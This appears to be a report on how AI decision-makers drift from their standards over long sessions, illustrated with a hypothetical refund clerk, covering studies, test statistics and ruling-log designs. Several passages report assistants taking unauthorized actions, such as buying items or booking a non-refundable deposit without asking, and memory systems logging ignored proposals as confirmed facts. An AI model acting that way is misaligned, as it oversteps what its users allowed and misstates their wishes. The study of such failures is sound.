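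Self-conditioning can produce either a plateau in accuracy or what looks like a steady decline. Suppose a clerk's error rate is 2% plus half the share of its past rulings that were wrong. The rate will climb from 2% and level off at 4%, because 2% plus half of 4% is 4%. If the fraction is nine tenths instead of half, the rate will level off at 20%, but so slowly that a short test would show a steady decline in accuracy.

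### Reminders and corrected records

Dongre and colleagues also tested reminders in simulated customer-service conversations, where three models played customers with a fixed goal. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised an AI judge's ratings of how well the models kept to the goal by about half to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

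The estimated equilibria in the rewriting task are less convincing. Reminders lowered the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall. The 17.6 is also doubtful because b was −2.444 with reminders, so the fitted equation multiplies any distance from equilibrium by −1.444 each turn. The divergence would swing more and more widely instead of settling. A single line probably can't describe a conversation in which reminders arrive at only two of the eight turns.

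The reminder's content also affects the result. Serval changed one of Qwen3-8B's past answers to make the count 10 too high, and the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. But when Serval repeated the task's rules before every record, in all eight runs the model made a mistake within 25 steps about which codes it had seen. Similarly, Tian and colleagues found that labelling each item's status worked better than restating the rule.

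Kruthof had models restate the brief after turns 2 and 4. This reduced the share of proposals that fell short from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but barely changed it for Llama-3.3-70B, Flash-Lite or Gemini 3.1 Pro. This would be expected if the models already had the constraints available but were not applying them.

A shop might instead remove the errors from the history. Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only the most recent turns let a model continue for longer, but its task was to keep a running total, which needs only the last answer. In many tasks, past actions have effects that remain after the text is deleted, such as a refund the clerk wrongly paid.

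In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over half-finished planning tasks in which an earlier agent had saved a wrong value. When the researchers added a note identifying the error and giving the correct value, the models got 66% of the next entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history as if the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong value in place, the score fell from 50% to 44%.

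For the shop, a note that the work-trip refund was a mistake and has already gone out looks safer than a history in which the clerk appears to have refused it, even though the two edits differ in more than honesty. The note is a message from the user, while the altered history changes the agent's own action.

### Views that change with reading

A session can also move a model's standard when it contains no mistakes and nobody argues. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compares how a model answers a question and which actions it chooses when its context is empty and after it has filled up. Some of the added text comes from debates about the question, and some from reading and research with no attempt to persuade.

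AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), an account of the work by the researcher Jiayi Geng, reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after reading 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. The text was only in the model's context and did not change its parameters, although the article calls this training. Models generally moved toward whatever they had read, and more capable models often moved further.

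A refund clerk's reading is also one-sided, since it normally hears only from customers. If one-sided reading can shift rulings as well as political views, the clerk could become more lenient even without comparing cases. Asking it to state its policy might not reveal the change, because AIhub also reports that a model's choices can shift while its stated position stays the same.

### When another model takes over

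The model itself can also change during a session, because companies upgrade models or switch to another when one is overloaded. The new model then inherits rulings it did not make. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. Model A wrote all the replies except the last, which model B wrote. The effect of the switch is:

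Δ = average score (A, then B) − average score (B throughout)

On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, having a different model write the earlier replies changed scores by about −8 to +13 percentage points. GPT-5 nano gained the most, when it followed Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the most, when it followed GPT-5 nano. Some of this may reflect the quality of the first model's replies, because the score depends partly on how well that model followed the early instructions.

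The other benchmark avoids that problem by scoring only the last answer to a series of questions about a passage. The effects were smaller, at most about 4 points on a 100-point scale. But the passage was still in the context, so the new model could have checked every answer against it. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the new model sometimes relied on the previous model's answers instead.

Across both benchmarks, 34 of the 144 switches had a statistically significant effect, when chance alone would produce about seven. Most of the variation came from how much a model's replies generally help or harm whichever model follows, and how well a model generally performs with a history it did not write. An operator can therefore learn a good deal by testing each model with a few others.

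Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through a new model before an upgrade. A shop could have the new clerk rule on the same claims twice, once after the old clerk's queue and once in a fresh context. If the rulings differ, it would be safer to let the old clerk finish its queue and start the new one in a fresh session.

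## How can precedent drift be measured?

To measure precedent drift, a tester compares rulings on one target case, such as the work-trip claim, after two different histories. Everything else should stay the same, including the rule, the model version and its settings, and the length of the history. The tester can keep the length the same by replacing the hospital case with an ordinary return, as in the paired queues of Tian and colleagues.

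The right variable to change depends on the question. Changing one earlier ruling shows that ruling's influence, and shuffling the same cases shows the effect of their order. Adding turns shows the effect of a longer session, but to tell whether the added text or the added rulings matter, the tester also needs a version with extra text and no extra rulings, as in Serval's experiment.

### The noise floor

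Before changing anything, the tester should run the same prompt several times. How often the rulings differ between these runs is the noise floor, and only changes beyond it can count as drift.

The noise floor has to be measured for each model. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four AI judges repeat the same comparisons ten times, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so their flip rates might differ on others.

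Subtracting the noise floor from a flip rate can hide a real effect. Suppose the clerk wrongly approves the work trip in 2% of runs after an ordinary return and in 8% after the hospital case. If the tester pairs one run of each kind at random, the two rulings differ 9.7% of the time. Two reruns after the ordinary return differ 3.9% of the time, and two after the hospital case differ 14.7% of the time, so the average noise floor is 9.3%. Subtracting it leaves less than half a percentage point, even though the rate of wrong approvals quadrupled.

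In general, if the two approval rates are p and q, the excess is:

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

Squaring a small difference makes it tiny, so it is better to compare the approval rates directly, which here differ by 6 points. Counting flips is still useful for finding changes that cancel out in the average, such as when some customers gain a refund and others lose one. For this reason, *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which tests how garbled text affects AI judges that look for bias, counts the flips in each direction separately.

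### How many sessions a test needs

Suppose the shop expects those rates of 2% and 8%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the precedent has no effect. The usual approximation for the number of sessions in each arm, or version of the experiment, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.08 − 0.02)²

n = 7.84 × 0.0932 / 0.0036 ≈ 203

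The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets hold the random variation in the two arms, and the denominator is the square of the difference the shop wants to detect.

The shop then writes 203 pairs of queues that differ only in the earlier case, and decides in advance what counts as a wrong approval and how it will analyse the results. Tian and colleagues recorded such a plan in a time-stamped file before collecting the data for each of their main tests, a step that prevents researchers from choosing the most striking comparison afterwards. The shop should also alternate between the arms, because if it ran one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a model update overnight could look like a precedent effect.

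If the shop's expectations are right, it will see about 4 wrong approvals in one arm and 16 in the other. The 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 2 to 10 percentage points, so the test would show that the precedent matters but not precisely how much. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2% to 4%, would take about 1,140 sessions per arm, so finding no effect with 200 per arm would not rule out a doubling of the error rate.

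The calculation also assumes that every session is independent. If the shop runs the same pair of claims many times, the results will resemble each other, so each rerun adds less information than a new pair would. A standard correction multiplies the number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per pair and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same pair. With ten runs per pair and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, and the shop needs about 570 sessions per arm instead of 203. With only 20 pairs at that correlation, even unlimited reruns would give no more information than 20 / 0.2 = 100 independent sessions.

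Using the same target claims in both arms recovers some of this loss because it cancels out differences in how hard the claims are, though not differences in how much the precedent affects each claim.

Tian and colleagues' results show how much it matters to allow for related cases. After the look-alike, Gemma-4-E4B made 58 violations and Qwen3.8-27B made 17, and neither made any after the ordinary item. Yet a test that allowed for related cases gave a p-value of 0.058 for Gemma, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and 0.0009 for Qwen. This is probably because Gemma's violations came from a few cases, while Qwen's were more widely spread. Xie and Alanwar make a similar allowance for items that shared a batch.

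### A score that puts early rounds first

Approval rates treat a lapse on the second case like a lapse on the twentieth. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, propose a score called position-weighted consistency, which gives early rounds more weight:

f = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + … + sₙ₋₁γⁿ⁻¹

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model keeps its correct answer in round i and 0 if it does not. The discount γ is below one half, and the researchers used 0.45. Over four rounds, the weights are 1, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.09:

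| Record over four rounds | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 1.74 |
| Correct in the first round, wrong in the other three | 1.00 |
| Wrong in the first round, correct in the other three | 0.74 |

With γ below one half, a lapse in one round counts more than lapses in all the later rounds combined. In an eight-round test, the last round counts for less than 1 percent as much as the first. This weighting may suit a medical assistant whose first reply a patient acts on, but it suits precedent drift badly because drift may appear only after many cases.

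Li and colleagues tested six 2024 models on 700 multiple-choice questions and challenged their correct answers eight times, with messages ranging from "Are you sure?" to a false claim of expertise. GPT-4o scored highest for consistency, at 1.69 out of a possible 1.82, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 1.25. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest initial accuracy, 85%, but averaged 63% over the follow-ups, while GPT-4o went from 78% to 71%. When the researchers added GPT-4o's confidence in each earlier answer to the conversation, its average accuracy rose to 75%.

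The researchers challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score, even though it would never correct its mistakes. Every round also concerned the same question, so the score measures whether a ruling survives objections but not whether it affects the ruling for the next customer.

### How long until the first failure

Li and colleagues also averaged the round in which each model first changed its answer. Their formula counts conversations in which the model never changed its answer as round 9, but their text gives the value as −1, which would make the model that changed its answer least often appear to change it soonest.

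Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this problem. The hazard h(t) is the chance that a session fails at step t if it has not failed before. The survival curve S(t) is the share of sessions expected to get past step t without a failure:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose 100 sessions begin and the clerk wrongly approves the first case in 10 of them. Another 20 then end because the queue is empty. Of the remaining 70, the clerk wrongly approves the second case in 7. The hazard is 10% at both steps, so estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting the 20 short sessions as successes would give 83%, and leaving them out would give 79%. The method includes them in the first step but not the second, and assumes that they would have failed at the same rate as the others had they continued.

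Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this to 84,540 runs of a 20-step task based on the Stanford marshmallow test. At each step, an agent could take one marshmallow and stop, or wait. It received two if it waited to the end. Agents took the early reward in 17.6% of runs, and in 6.2% they took it at the first step.

The eight models had different hazard curves. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to give in at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late. A final success rate would hide these differences, which matter to an operator because shorter sessions would help with a late peak but not with an early one.

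The instructions, however, allowed a model to take the marshmallow at any time, so the task measured whether it kept to a plan, not whether it applied a standard to new cases. The models are also old by now. Each run ended at the first lapse, so the curves cannot show whether a model would have recovered.

The overall hazard can fall even if no individual session becomes safer as it goes on. Suppose half of all sessions have a 20% chance of failing at every step and the other half never fail. The overall hazard starts at 10% and falls to about 2% by the tenth step, because the failure-prone sessions drop out. Bogdanov and colleagues also mixed very different sessions. For example, telling an agent it was a child rather than an adult raised the odds of taking the early reward almost ninefold.

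The same problem may affect *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), which analysed nine models on the *Firm or Fickle?* questions. An abrupt change between one user message and the next raised the hazard of inconsistency, but a large cumulative change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. The paper suggests that models adapt. But conversations that stay consistent for longer have more time to accumulate change, and those that stay consistent through several abrupt changes were probably firmer from the start.

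### Anchor cases

If the clerk's refund rate rises from 10% to 15% over a month, the clerk may have become more lenient, or more customers may have had good claims. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates these explanations with anchors, a fixed set of cases that humans have already judged. The AI judge scores the anchors again at regular intervals. Since neither the anchors nor the human labels change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and those labels must come from the judge.

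Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of items. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each task, so an operator who checks rarely can easily miss a small change.

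Operators commonly run a significance test after every new score, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments on assistants' answers, this practice produced false alarms in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and, before each anchor score arrives, bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching twenty dollars is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the gambler plays. An operator who raises an alarm only when the total reaches a threshold like this can check it after every score without increasing the false alarm rate. The method raised false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams.

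Li's anchors detect a change in the judge, but they don't show whether a session caused it. To find out, the shop could put each anchor in both a fresh context and a copy of the session so far. It should discard the copy afterwards so that the anchor and its ruling don't become precedents.

| Anchor rulings in a fresh context | Anchor rulings in copies of the session | Likely explanation for a change in the refund rate |
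|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The claims changed |
| Changed | Changed by about as much | The model or its settings changed |
| Unchanged | Changed | The session moved the clerk's standard |

The third row shows drift from the whole session, which could come from precedents, pressure or length. Only a paired test can isolate the effect of one ruling. Anchors cover only the kinds of claim the shop put in the set, and the manager has to relabel the anchors if the rule changes.

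### How consistent are human judges?

Knowing how consistent people are would help in judging an AI's consistency. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate either released the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or required a secured bond. They matched each case with a similar one decided by the same magistrate and a similar one decided by a colleague. Most magistrates made the same decision in their own similar cases 60% to 80% of the time, while two different magistrates made the same decision in similar cases only about 50% to 60% of the time.

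Cases count as similar here if they are close on the facts in the court's database, with more weight on important facts such as the offence and the defendant's age. Two cases can match on all of these facts and still differ in a way that matters. In one pair, both defendants faced the same class of family-assault charge, but the magistrate released only one because the violence in the other case was worse, which the database did not record. A magistrate who properly distinguishes such cases will look inconsistent by this measure.

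Other choices make the magistrates look more consistent. Before matching the cases, the researchers removed about 18% of them because no simple model could explain the decisions. The paper also treats 50% agreement as chance, but magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases. Two decisions picked at random from that full set would agree about 71% of the time.

These figures are therefore a rough benchmark, and they are not comparable to an AI's rerun rate, which is measured on identical files. A fair comparison would have the model rule on the same pairs of court records.

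### What can mislead a test

Many experiments use one model to grade another, and the grader's mistakes can make real differences harder to detect. If a grader misses 10% of wrong approvals and wrongly flags 5% of correct refusals, true wrong-approval rates of 2% and 8% will appear as 6.7% and 11.8%, and the shop will need about 500 sessions per arm instead of 203. If the grader can read the whole session, the precedent might sway it too. Tian and colleagues avoided this by having a program check whether the model issued the command to delete or refund the item. If a model must do the grading, it should see only the rule, the target case and the ruling.

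Ambiguous cases also make drift harder to interpret. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 office tasks ten times on each of six models. When the task was vague, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the details of the agents' actions matched 28% less than on clear tasks. If a claim has no single right answer, the shop can measure whether a precedent changes the approval rate, but it can't call the change an error. It should report clear and ambiguous claims separately so that readers don't mistake a large shift on ambiguous claims for a rise in errors.

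Generated tasks make it easy to change one fact at a time, but they tend to follow a few templates, so a thousand of them may provide much less information than a thousand real claims. They can also make a rare situation common, for example by putting a misleading precedent in every session. If only one real session in fifty contains one, a 6-point effect adds 0.12 points to the shop's overall error rate. The shop could use its own past claims, with names removed, to check how large the effect is and how often misleading precedents occur.

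Providers can also change a model without notice. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a shift in severity in every pair, of up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. One model also became unavailable partway through the study, so it may not be possible to repeat a test later.

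### What one session cannot show

Suppose the shop reviews a single day's session and finds that the clerk approved 10% of late returns in the morning and 20% in the afternoon. The increase alone is not evidence of precedent drift, because the afternoon's customers may have had better reasons. To find out how the clerk would have ruled on the afternoon's claims after a different morning, the shop has to run them again with another history.

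Consistent rulings within one session don't show that the clerk was right, since it may have applied the wrong standard from the first case to the last. They also don't show whether another copy of the clerk, working on the same day, would have ruled the same way on the same claims. To check both, the shop has to send identical claims to several sessions and compare the rulings with each other and with the manager's own.

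## Does a written log of rulings keep later ones in line?

A ruling log is a written record of past rulings, with their facts and reasons, that a decision-maker consults before making new ones. With a log, the refund clerk could rule on each claim in a fresh context and read only the relevant entries. In a long session, the clerk reads everything that came earlier, including mistaken refunds, and loses it all when the session ends. A log lets the shop choose which rulings count, correct them, and give the same ones to every copy of the clerk.

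Short written rules can also be easier for a model to follow than the conversation they came from. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, tested this with corrections instead of rulings. A user corrected an agent's work on one company, and the researchers checked whether the agent applied the correction to another. With the original conversation in view, it complied 69% of the time. Adding short rules distilled from past work raised this to 90%. In new sessions without the old conversation, the agent complied 55% of the time with retrieved excerpts and 95% with distilled rules, which used less than a tenth of the text.

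Part of the gain came from lessons about failed tool calls, which no user had stated. The same team built the system and the test, and the rules also reached the agent at better-chosen moments, so the wording of the rules may not explain the whole gain.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose a customer returns a coat on day 36 because a pipe burst at home. The shop's rule does not settle whether a burst pipe is a "comparable emergency", so the ruling is worth recording.

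| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | Coat returned on day 36 and now out of season. A pipe burst on day 28, and the customer had to move out for a week. The customer sent a plumber's invoice. |
| Rule applied | After 30 days, refund only if illness or a comparable emergency kept the customer from returning the item in time. |
| Outcome | Refund granted. |
| Deciding reason | The flood forced the customer out of the home over the deadline. |
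| Scope | Sudden damage to the customer's home that overlaps the deadline. |
| Status | In force. |

The facts include one that counted against the refund, so that the clerk can tell whether a later claim is stronger or weaker. Without the deciding reason, the entry could be read as allowing a refund to anyone with a domestic problem and an invoice. The scope limits which later cases the reason covers, and the manager should approve it because a clerk could easily word it too broadly. The status can be in force, limited (the shop has since narrowed the scope) or overruled.

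Vahdat and Vaezipoor's results suggest keeping the logged reason short. When they attached a one-sentence justification to each rule, compliance stayed flat or fell slightly in every model they tested. They think a justification sometimes leads a model to override the rule. The clerk needs the fact that decided the earlier case, but probably not an argument for the shop's policy.

### Ruling on a new case

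Another customer returns boots on day 37 because builders were replacing the kitchen. The clerk could handle the claim in five steps:

1. It writes down the facts and the rule before opening the log.
2. It searches for entries under the same rule with similar facts, leaving out overruled ones, and finds the burst pipe.
3. It follows the entry if the deciding reason applies. Otherwise it distinguishes the entry by naming a relevant fact that was different. The kitchen work was planned, so the customer could have posted the boots beforehand, and the clerk refuses.
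4. A separate check compares the ruling with the rule and the entry before the clerk sends it.
5. The clerk drafts a new entry on planned building work, which has no force until the manager confirms it.

This design has not been tested as a whole. Researchers have tested some of its parts separately, including a record of commitments, status labels, a check before acting, and a way to reopen decisions. None of those tests required a model to distinguish a precedent or keep a long line of its own rulings consistent.

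### Recording a commitment and obeying it

A model can have the right log entry in its context and still rule against it. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, Kawada (2026) measured this kind of failure with 816 scheduling, seating and logic problems. The user added conditions over four to ten turns, such as not scheduling Bob on Tuesday, and the system copied them into a ledger. After each turn, a solver (a program that checks logical conditions exactly) tested whether the ledger was consistent and whether the model's answer obeyed it.

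Kawada tested four open-weight models with and without the ledger. In another version, Kawada also told the model when the ledger contradicted itself or the answer conflicted with the ledger, and allowed up to two more attempts. The table gives the share of turns with a correct answer.

| Model | No ledger | Ledger | Ledger and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 25.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 38.2% |
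| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 53.7% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1% | 50.0% | 62.7% |

In 98% to 100% of the failures that remained after feedback, the ledger was consistent but the answer contradicted it. Kawada calls these failures "satisfiable drift". They are not precedent drift, because no earlier ruling had changed the model's standard. Even with feedback, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% correct at turn one to 40% at turn ten.

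Both results partly reflect how Kawada built the problems. The user's conditions always had a solution, so an accurate ledger could never contradict itself, whereas a log of real rulings can. Later turns were also harder because the conditions accumulated, reaching 11 to 13 on average by the end. Kawada concludes that the models forget, but the ledger was in their prompt, so they may instead have failed to find an answer that met every condition.

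A model can record a commitment and still break it. The ledger alone made two of the four models slightly worse. When the system reported that an answer broke the ledger, Qwen3-8B ended up with a correct answer only 4% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b 33%. The feedback did not say which condition was broken, and Kawada proposes adding that. The refund clerk's check should likewise name the entry a ruling conflicts with. Asking the clerk to recite its log would not be enough, since Kruthof's models restated their constraints accurately while breaking them.

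### A check before the action

In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a ledger with a check that runs before an assistant acts. In one of their scenarios, an assistant tells the user that it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user either agrees or changes the subject. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept if the user agreed, and ask first if the user changed the subject.

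When given the whole history, four models got both versions right in only 3% to 14% of pairs.

The system keeps a ledger of arrangements. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, what it covers, the supporting dialogue, and a status of confirmed, scoped, pending, revised or rejected. The assistant's own proposals stay pending until the user accepts them. Before an action with outside effects, the model finds the relevant entry and judges whether its scope covers the action. Fixed rules then allow or block the action. The system also searches the original dialogue for anything the ledger missed.

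With the whole history available, this raised DeepSeek-Flash's share of correct pairs from 6% to 56% and Qwen3.8-Flash's from 13% to 49%. In cases where they should have asked a question, both models went from taking unauthorized actions just over half the time to about one time in eight.

The ledger deserves only part of the credit. Chen and colleagues also ran the checks without it, using a commercial-style memory system called MemOS:

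| Model | MemOS alone | With checks, no ledger | With checks and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 21% | 27% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 13% | 36% | 41% |

The ledger clearly helped DeepSeek, but the small difference for Qwen could be chance. A shop might therefore get much of the benefit by checking each refund against the rule and the original messages before it builds a log. It should also decide what happens when the check breaks down. Chen and colleagues' system lets the action proceed in that case, but a shop would probably prefer to hold the refund.

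A model can also introduce errors into a log as it writes it. In one case, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user ignored the suggestion and asked when their passport expired. The memory system recorded that the user preferred author-read audiobooks, and all four models later bought one without asking. When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored proposals that the user had ignored, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user.

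A refund clerk could make the same mistake with a passing remark. If it tells the customer with the burst pipe that a cancelled flight might also qualify, that remark should not enter the log as a ruling, so the clerk's draft entries should have no force until the manager confirms them.

### Reopening a decision when its facts change

A ruling can be right when the clerk makes it and wrong by the time the shop carries it out. Suppose the clerk approves an exchange for a coat that is in stock, to be sent when the old coat arrives in ten days. If the new coat has a 2% chance per day of selling out, there is about an 82% chance that it will still be in stock then, however carefully the clerk checked on the first day. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, express this limit as e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which the fact changes and t is the delay.

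The proposed remedy is a ledger that records what each decision depends on. In one example, an assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces a power cut from 19:50 in every area that a certain substation supplies. The notice doesn't mention the restaurant or its district, so a search for the restaurant's name would miss it. The ledger holds the action time, the last moment to change the plan, the evidence and background facts. When the assistant decides, it also writes three to eight "watch conditions", which describe events that would spoil the plan. The system checks incoming news against these conditions and sends likely matches back for review.

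The researchers tested this on 128 invented decisions, half of which later news should have changed. Without any news, every model was right 50% of the time. Claude did best when it received all the decisive news, even though many misleading notices came with it. The two weaker models did best with slightly less of the decisive news and far fewer misleading notices:

| What the system matched news against | Decisive news delivered | Misleading notices delivered (of 96) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct | Qwen3-235B correct | Ministral 8B correct |
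|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision's own text | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| The text and all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| The text and watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |

The weaker models gained little because they abandoned decisions they should have kept. When the models received only related news that did not change the best choice, Claude kept all of its decisions, while Qwen3-235B kept 41% and Ministral 8B kept 19%. Many of the errors involved timing, such as dropping a plan because of a disruption that would end before the plan began.

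Merimi and colleagues separate the two sources of error with a formula for accuracy:

A = (1 − π)K + π[ρS + (1 − ρ)L]

Here π is the share of decisions that should change, and K is the chance that the model keeps a decision that should stand. ρ is the chance that decisive news arrives, S is the chance that the model then changes its decision, and L is the chance that it changes its decision without the news. Suppose half the decisions should change, the news arrives 90% of the time, and the model changes those decisions whenever the news arrives and never otherwise. If the model keeps 95% of the decisions that should stand, its accuracy is 92.5%. If it keeps 40% of them while using the same ledger, its accuracy is 65%.

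For a ruling log, the dependencies would include the plumber's invoice and the current wording of the rule. If the invoice turns out to be forged, or the manager redefines "comparable emergency", the shop should review the entry and any later ones that relied on it. It may be too late to recover the refund, but the shop can still stop using the ruling as a precedent.

### What a summary can lose

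Systems often summarise a long history to fit it in the context, and a carelessly worded summary can change a precedent without anyone making a new ruling. For example, "refunds for sudden damage to the home" might become "be flexible about problems at home", which would cover the kitchen builders.

*Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) proposes breaking a history into separate commitments before shortening it. Each commitment's record lists its type, subject, value, scope and source, along with the system's confidence in it and the risk of losing it. The record also distinguishes "must" from "should" and "rejected". The errors to look for include lost commitments, weakened ones, reversed negatives, changed scope, invented requirements and rejected choices that reappear. The last error could lead the refund clerk to treat an overruled refund as good precedent.

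The researchers tested the idea on five prompts and conversations, each with 12 to 15 critical commitments. Free prose summaries were 68% shorter than the originals but kept only 61% of the commitments. Carefully structured prose and the researchers' special notation both kept all the commitments and were 24% and 22% shorter, respectively. The perfect scores are weak evidence because the same people chose the commitments, wrote the summaries and scored them. The researchers recommend a better test, in which an independent model reconstructs the commitments from the summary alone. A shop could run this test on its log before discarding a transcript.

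### How a log can reproduce old mistakes

Suppose the clerk wrongly refunds a work trip, records that travel counts as an emergency, and follows that entry in later cases. The shop then deletes the entry, but when the clerk reviews its past refunds to write new guidance, it sees several refunded work trips and infers the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

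Their direct evidence for the process is limited. In most of six settings, an agent's new lessons were more likely to be suspect, by up to 55 percentage points, when it derived them while exposed to a suspect earlier lesson. But a lesson counted as suspect if tasks went worse when the agent used it, and those tasks may just have been harder.

The case against storing such lessons is stronger. The researchers had agents practise simulated household chores, online shopping and science tasks, then tested them on new ones. One design kept records of past attempts, drew lessons from them when a task required it, and discarded the lessons afterwards. Averaged over three models, it succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks, against 49.0% for agents that stored only their lessons. Agents with no memory succeeded on about 41%, so memory usually helped, despite the paper's title.

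Storing the lessons also hurt performance in a comparison that changed nothing else. Llama-4-Scout's success rate on household chores fell from 54.7% to 26.7% when the lessons were stored, slightly below its 29.3% with no memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost only about 3 percentage points on the same chores.

This seems to conflict with Vahdat and Vaezipoor's finding that distilled rules work better than raw records. The source of the rules may explain the difference. Many of their rules came from users' corrections, and the rest came from tool calls that visibly failed. Wang and colleagues' agents drew general lessons from whole attempts, where it is harder to tell which step mattered. An AI refund clerk gets no error message when it pays an undeserved refund, so the rules it infers from its own rulings need outside confirmation more than the rules its manager gives it.

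### Why refusals belong in the log too

A log can entrench a bad ruling even if the clerk never generalises from it. Suppose that in a fresh context the clerk wrongly refunds 2% of work trips. It would make about two mistakes in 100 such claims. If it instead logs its first ruling and follows that every time, it has a 98% chance of getting all 100 right and a 2% chance of getting all 100 wrong. The expected number of mistakes is still two, but the log has made the rulings perfectly consistent.

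The result is much worse if the clerk records only exceptions, which may seem natural because refusals look routine. Correct refusals then set no precedent, so the clerk judges each claim afresh until the first mistaken refund, which every later ruling follows. The chance that the nth claim gets a wrong refund is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50% at the 35th claim and reaches 87% at the 100th. The shop should log refusals as well as refunds whenever they settle a recurring question.

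These calculations assume that the clerk always follows its log and that nobody corrects it. Real clerks would stray from the log, but a log spreads each mistake to every copy that reads it, whereas a bad ruling made without one affects only that session.

### What an overruling rule would add

The shop needs a rule for who may replace an entry, on what grounds, and what happens to the rulings that followed it. The manager should make these replacements, because a clerk that could overrule entries in the middle of a claim might do so whenever a customer argued well. The manager could replace an entry if it conflicts with the written rule, relies on facts that proved false, or requires the opposite outcome from another entry.

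Counting entries is a poor way to settle conflicts between logged rulings. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system gives priority to the rule of the person now asking, then to the rule with more corrections behind it, and applies neither if there is no majority. That suits a team whose members have different preferences. In a refund log, it would favour the customer, or else choose an early mistake because the clerk had copied it many times.

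When the manager overrules the work-trip entry, the log should keep it with its new status, the date, the reason and a link to the replacement. The clerk should normally see only the replacement, because old text left in view can mislead a model. In a test by Chen and colleagues, three models asked before booking a campsite with a $95 non-refundable deposit. All three booked it once the researchers added an earlier proposal to book such sites automatically, without noting that the user had ignored the proposal. When the researchers included that note, two of the three did not book.

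The shop must then find the later rulings that the bad entry influenced. A list of the entries the clerk cited would be incomplete, because a model may respond to text it never mentions. Wang and colleagues instead propose tracking every stored lesson that was in the context during an attempt. A refund log could likewise record which entries were in the context for each ruling, so that the manager can find every ruling the overruled entry may have influenced and rerun it without that entry. The manager could still honour refunds that customers had already relied on.

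### A fresh context or a selective log

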